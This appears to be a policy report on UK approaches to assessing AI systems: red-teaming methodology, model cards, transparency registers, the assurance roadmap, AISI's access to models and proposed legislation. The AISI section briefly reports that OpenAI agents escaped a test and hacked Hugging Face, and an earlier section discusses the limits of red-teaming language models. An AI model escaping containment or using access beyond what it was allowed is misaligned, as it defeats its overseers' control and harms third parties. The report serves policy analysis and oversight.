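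By that system's scores, the models trained with human feedback became harder to attack as they grew, while the other versions showed no clear trend with size. Picking the least harmful of 16 answers gave the strongest protection, but often because the assistant was evasive. The success rates are dated and can't be carried over to the far more capable models of 2026, but the study's problems of method are still relevant.

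It was hard to decide what counted as a success. Three reviewers rated a sample of 1,000 conversations on the same scale the workers had used. Agreement between the reviewers and the original worker was only 0.32 on Fleiss's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is roughly what chance would produce. It rose to 0.49 when the researchers reduced the scale to success or failure. Some answers also needed expertise to judge, and the researchers didn't know whether their workers had it. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026), a later paper, is also about how to evaluate harmfulness in red teaming.

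The workers also tried too narrow a range of attacks. About 80% of the attacks came from roughly 50 people, and some workers repeated simple templates to earn money faster. No worker tried to get harmful computer code from the models, although the models had been trained on some code. Anthropic's staff found a type of attack that worked but was missing from the workers' data.

A red team can show that a fault exists, provided that people agree it is a fault, but it can't show that no faults remain. If 3,000 attempts all fail, a statistician could be 95% confident that the success rate for attempts like those is below about 1 in 1,000. Across a million similar conversations, that would still allow up to 1,000 harmful answers. We can also infer little from this estimate about an attacker who tries something the red team never thought of.

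The Institute says that red teaming lacks agreed standards and poses risks to the workers who do it, who are often low-paid. Anthropic took some care to protect its workers. It warned them about disturbing content, let them choose topics they could tolerate, and paid at least California's minimum wage, then $15 an hour. Surveys and informal feedback suggested that most enjoyed the work. But the workers were giving this feedback to the company that paid them, and one company's precautions don't establish a norm for the industry.

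### Checklists, model cards and datasheets

Safety checklists come from engineering and manufacturing, and surgeons and pilots use them too. In AI, a checklist can remind a team to complete a task or prompt it to discuss a risk. The Institute envisages using one throughout an AI system's lifecycle. The European Commission's expert group on AI published one such checklist, the *Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, in 2020. Checklists offer little help with assessing, weighing or reducing a risk once a team has found it. The council, for example, could tick a box for "considered disabled claimants" without deciding whether a 15% rate of wrong flags was acceptable. The Institute would therefore combine checklists with other methods.

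Documentation is for people who build on or buy someone else's work. A model card records a model's design, intended uses and test results. A datasheet records what a dataset contains and how it was collected and processed. Both often include prompts about risk. If a datasheet showed that the fraud software had been trained on very few claims from disabled people, the council would know to test how the software handles such claims before buying it.

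The Institute doesn't say when developers should write these documents or what limits their usefulness. A datasheet would logically come with the dataset and a model card with the model, and the developer would have to update the card whenever the model changed. The main weakness is probably that developers write the documents themselves, so a buyer may not know which tests the developer left out.

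### Public registers and the UK standard

A register gives the public some of the information that a model card gives a buyer. In its 2023 report, the Institute cited trials in a dozen places, including Amsterdam, Helsinki and Barcelona, and pilots in Chile that were leading towards compulsory disclosure. It does not specify when a system should be registered or name any limits of registers, though elsewhere it describes public-sector reporting as "sporadic".

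The UK's version is the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS), a template for public bodies to explain how and why they use an algorithmic tool and to share the results of any impact assessments. The standard was still being piloted when the Institute described it. In February 2024 the government made it compulsory for central government departments, and that December it set out the details in the *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024).

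The duty covers all ministerial and non-ministerial departments, along with arm's-length bodies (public bodies that operate at some distance from ministers) if they provide public services or regularly deal with the public. They must publish a record for any tool that significantly influences decisions affecting the public or that interacts with the public directly. This includes benefits-scoring tools and website chatbots, but not software that schedules internal meetings. The duty begins at the pilot stage, when a tool may already be affecting people. Departments can withhold details on grounds such as national security or commercial confidentiality, largely following freedom of information law.

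By April 2026 there were 125 published records, according to *Designing transparency for government AI*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site. Departments had also met a target to publish, by the end of 2025, a record for every qualifying tool they had identified as of March that year, but the target didn't cover their arm's-length bodies. Outsiders can't calculate a compliance rate without an independent count of the tools in use, and researchers had a similar problem in New York. The government recommends that local councils publish records but doesn't require it, so the council with the fraud software could choose not to.

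## What the report asked of the UK Government and what followed

The Ada Lovelace Institute ends its 2023 report with seven measures that the government could take to make assessments more common and more reliable.

| Measure | Problem in 2023 | What the Institute suggested |
|---|---|---|
| Incentives | Developers did not assess risk as a matter of course, and companies seldom reported it when they did | Legal duties, procurement rules, conditions on access to data, official advice, prizes |
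| Published case studies | Few assessments of real systems were public, so it was hard to compare methods | Accounts of how an assessment changed a system, with help from independent researchers |
| Standards | No one had agreed what an assessment must contain | Agreed standards, with a warning that technical standards bodies may lack the right skills |
| Sector guidance | General methods reflect only what their designers know | Extra prompts or adapted methods for fields such as healthcare and recruitment |
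| Skills | Few technology staff knew how to involve the public | New roles that draw on policy, design, sociology and anthropology |
| Regulatory capacity | Some regulators with relevant expertise were short of resources | More resources, and power to investigate AI harms |
| Third-party assessors | Outsiders lacked money and access to systems | Legal rights to important data and technical information |

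The Institute does not choose between the incentives, although they would reach different organisations. A legal duty could cover every developer, while a procurement rule covers only companies that sell to the public sector, and a condition on data access, as in the planned NHS assessment, covers only those that want the data. Prizes would probably attract teams that already take assessment seriously. The Institute notes that many people were calling for mandates, but it doesn't recommend a general one for the UK.

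The report also gives no costs, dates or order of priority. The order matters because the measures depend on each other. For example, it is hard to write a good standard before anyone has published case studies, and hard to train people to a standard before it exists.

The Institute uses "third parties" largely to mean outsiders who examine a system without the company's permission. Its example is The Markup, a news organisation that found Facebook was receiving sensitive medical information from hospital websites. No client had hired The Markup, and Facebook had no reason to help it.

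The Institute published a second report in the same month, *Regulating AI in the UK*, with 18 recommendations. It covers the white paper's whole plan for regulation, including whether regulators should have a legal duty to apply the five principles. The seven measures concern only how people assess AI systems and check each other's assessments.

### The central risk function and other early steps

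The government did set up the central risk function. In its February 2024 response to the white paper consultation, it said it was recruiting a team to monitor AI risks across sectors. The team worked inside DSIT as the Central AI Risk Function. The government also planned to consult on a register of AI risks across the economy, but does not appear to have published one.

The Institute had hoped the function would help coordinate and standardise assessment, but there is little sign that it has. The Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, reported in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) that many regulators deal with some AI harms but no single body coordinates their work. The AI Security Institute (AISI), which the government founded in 2023 to test advanced models, took on much of the work on severe risks. The government acknowledges that AISI does not cover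 assurance across the whole supply chain. A new prime minister reorganised departments in July 2026, and it isn't clear where the risk team now sits.

The government has partly responded to several of the seven measures. It made transparency records compulsory for central departments, and DSIT published guidance on AI in recruitment in March 2024. DSIT also ran something close to a prize, the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which awarded more than £500,000 to four teams with new ways to audit AI for bias in healthcare, recruitment, finance and higher education. In 2024, the government also announced £10 million to build up regulators' AI skills. Two years later, the Joint Committee on Human Rights still discussed regulators' resources and technical expertise among the problems with existing protections.

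### The 2025 roadmap

The government responded most directly to the skills, standards and third-party measures in September 2025, when it published its roadmap for third-party assurance. DSIT counted 524 companies in the UK assurance market, which employed about 12,500 people and contributed £1.01 billion to the economy in 2024. Independent third-party firms were a fairly small part of this market, and DSIT identified four obstacles to their growth.

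Customers can't easily judge the quality of assurance providers. Certificates in AI assurance skills existed, but no organisation accredited by UKAS, the national accreditation service, issued any of them. DSIT also cited a World Privacy Forum report suggesting that up to 38% of AI governance tools may use measures that could cause harm.

An auditor may need to understand machine learning, law, governance and the sector where a system operates. Research with the Alan Turing Institute found that auditors must also be able to judge a system's effects on society. People had no clear route into the work, and firms mostly trained their own staff.

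An auditor might need access to anything from a few documents to the inner workings of a model. Clients may refuse because they want to protect trade secrets, or because they don't know what the auditor needs and fear sharing too much.

AI changes quickly, assurance firms often can't see how developers build new systems, and investors have little reason to pay for new testing methods. DSIT therefore announced an £11 million AI Assurance Innovation Fund.

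These obstacles match the Institute's diagnosis fairly well, but in the roadmap "third party" now means a firm that a client hires, and the work on information access concerns what the client should share with that firm. The roadmap does nothing to help journalists or academics examine a system against the company's wishes, although the Institute had asked for legal access so that such outsiders could do so.

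The government's interest is partly commercial. It estimates that the AI assurance market could reach £18.8 billion by 2035, nearly 19 times its 2024 size, if the UK removes barriers to AI adoption. When ministers launched the next stage of the plan, a director of techUK put the potential growth at six-fold.

### Certification and accreditation

Suppose the council hires a firm to audit its fraud software. Certification is a statement by an independent body that something meets a set standard. The auditor could hold a personal certificate, earned by passing an exam. The firm could hold a certificate for its process, showing that it tests for bias in a recognised way. The software could have a product certificate.

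Accreditation is formal recognition that an organisation is competent to certify, test or inspect. Because anyone could otherwise set up a company and sell certificates, the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS) would check whether the body that issued a certificate was competent and impartial.

Certification depends on an agreed standard, because a certificate only confirms that something meets a written requirement. The Institute warned in 2023 that, until standards existed, any developer could claim to have done an assessment and the public would not know what it involved. Suppose a supplier tells a council that it has "assessed" its software for bias. If a standard required separate error rates for disabled and other claimants, with a minimum sample size, a certificate would confirm that someone had done that test. If the standard required only "appropriate consideration of bias",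 the certificate would add very little to the supplier's word.

One available international standard, ISO/IEC 42001, sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI. In 2025 UKAS was piloting accreditation for bodies that certify organisations against it. Such a certificate could show that a supplier has a procedure for dealing with bias, but not the error rate of its software.

DSIT considered three ways to raise quality: building a profession, certifying assurance processes and accrediting assurance firms. It chose to start with the profession. Its main objection to certifying processes was that best practice is unsettled, so a certificate could suggest a consensus that doesn't exist and make firms slower to adopt better methods. Assurance work is also often bespoke, which makes it hard to certify. DSIT was concerned about cost too. Under the Common Criteria, an older scheme for certifying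 the security of computer products, approval took an average of six months to a year, and many firms opted out because of the expense. Accrediting assurance firms had similar problems because their services vary widely and there are few standards to judge them by.

This order is reasonable if the standards are years away. However, a profession also needs some agreement about what its members should know, and DSIT accepts that it may be too early for a regulated professional body. A register of qualified auditors would not cover suppliers that assess their own products instead of hiring an auditor. DSIT also left product certification out of the plan, so buyers may eventually know a good deal about the auditor but still have no certificate for the software.

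The Institute supports building an AI assurance profession, a question it had studied in its interviews for *Going pro?*. Lara Groves, the study's first author, later said the Institute's research had found that a professionalised sector would help developers and deployers demonstrate trustworthiness and reliability. This is plausible, but interviews can show only what experts expect, and some of the interviewees work in assurance and would benefit from higher professional status. Evidence that certified auditors find more faults than uncertified ones would be more persuasive, but no one can collect it until a certification scheme exists.

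### The consortium and the measurement centre

In June 2026 the government launched the AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium to start building the profession. BCS, the professional body for IT, leads the group. BCS's *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI* lists the other founding members as UKAS, the British Standards Institution, the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the Chartered Quality Institute, the Ada Lovelace Institute and two independent experts. Industry takes part through an advisory group. techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026) says this group is meant to represent companies that build, buy and deploy AI. The core group has no equivalent body for patients, benefit claimants or others on whom organisations use AI.

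The consortium has an initial term of one year. BCS's *AI assurance leading a new profession responsibly* sets out what it should produce in that time:

- a framework of the skills that assurance professionals need;
- a voluntary code of ethics, with a process for registering people who follow it;
- a statement of the information that different kinds of assurance require;
- recommendations on data standards and on compatibility with other countries' rules;
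- recommendations on how the profession should grow.

The first year ends in mid-2027, so it is too early to judge the results. The information-access work may be the most useful, because the government has said it will look for ways to put the resulting guidelines into practice. The code's weakness is that it is voluntary. An auditor who breaks it might lose a place on the register but could keep working for any client willing to hire them.

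The Centre for AI Measurement, run by the UK's national measurement institute, NPL, addresses the more basic problem of how to measure an AI system's behaviour reliably enough to set a standard. NPL's *Centre for AI Measurement official launch* describes the centre's aim as more repeatable and comparable ways of assessing AI. If two auditors measure the same software's bias and get different answers, a standard that sets a maximum error rate is of little use. The centre must also help companies develop and validate assurance products, with a focus on highly capable AI.

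The centre has taken most of the innovation money. Horton (2026), in *NPL to lead new Centre for AI Measurement*, calls it a central pillar of the AI Assurance Innovation Fund, which DSIT had set at £11 million. The contract notice on Find a Tender (2026), the government's procurement site, gives a value of £10.5 million before VAT over four years from April 2026. If all of that comes from the fund, only about £500,000 is left for anyone else. NPL received the contract by direct award, without open competition, although DSIT had said in the roadmap that the fund would open for applications in spring 2026. Public funding for measurement is sensible because private firms have little reason to pay for methods their competitors can use. But small firms with new ideas may get much less than the roadmap led them to expect.

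### AISI's access to new models

AISI is the closest thing the UK has to an independent public assessor of the most advanced models. It has more than 100 technical specialists but no legal right to examine a model. Developers voluntarily let it test their models, often before release.

The limits of this arrangement became clear in 2026. In July, several OpenAI agents escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and datasets. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to ministers to ask whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). A few days later, Jones reported that Anthropic had released its Claude Mythos 5.1 model without giving it to AISI, the first time the company had done so (*Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, 2026).

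On 25 September Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, described reports that AISI would not get to test new models from either company. The White House was also involved in the decision. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, cited reports on 11 October that it was reversing a decision to block British officials from testing advanced US models. The next day the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament that AISI was evaluating the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He credited this to several weeks of talks with the laboratories and the US government (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*).

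### The dispute over legislation

Two parliamentary committees concluded that the UK needs new law. In September 2026, the Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a dedicated AI bill and a new regulator. Its main concern was systems already in use, such as tools that profile prisoners in ways that disproportionately affect Black and minority ethnic people. It also objected that developers can pass liability to the organisations that deploy their systems, even though those organisations are often less able to find the risks. Rijo (2026), in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*, counts 20 recommendations, including due diligence duties for developers and a ban on using AI to infer people's emotions.

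The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026, focuses on the most advanced models. It identifies ten gaps in the UK's safety framework, several of which concern assurance. AISI has no statutory power to access models. Nobody independently verifies developers' safety claims, which is the Institute's 2023 warning applied to the most powerful systems. Developers don't have to produce safety evidence before release or report incidents afterwards, and the government lacks powers to restrict or halt deployment. The committee wants legislation to address known risks, a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, a digital rights framework, criminal penalties for misusing models, and an international convention.

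The government agrees with part of this diagnosis. Narayan told Parliament that it could not rely solely on AI companies to assess their own risks, but his October statement contains no general AI bill and no statutory right of access for AISI. He promised to explore how British expertise in computer hardware could help verify developers' claims, and to consider strengthening a cyber security bill already before Parliament, for instance on reporting near misses. Narayan (2026) had told the business committee's chair in a September letter that the "full range of potential interventions" remained under consideration.

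Ministers have two main reasons for relying on the market. The first is the roadmap's objection to early certification, that strict requirements could lock in poor methods and shut out small firms. The second is their hope that better assurance will encourage businesses to adopt AI. The weakness in this argument is demand, because a company with a biased product has little reason to pay for an audit that may expose it. DSIT itself says that market incentives to invest in new assurance methods are weak. New York's experience suggests that a badly drafted legal duty doesn't solve this problem either.

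The other reason is jurisdiction. According to Butcher, the government was preparing in October to call for international regulation. Most of the leading developers are in the USA and China, and the business committee accepts that they are beyond the UK's legal reach. If Parliament had given AISI a right to test every new model sold in Britain, the White House could still have told American companies not to comply, and those companies might have kept their products out of the UK. The committee therefore wants an international convention alongside domestic law, and it wants the UK to use its 2027 G20 presidency to secure one.

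The argument from jurisdiction is much weaker for ordinary uses of AI. A British council that uses software to investigate British claimants is already subject to UK law, wherever the supplier is based. Parliament could require the council to commission an independent audit before using the software, and specify what the auditor must test, without needing an agreement with any other country.
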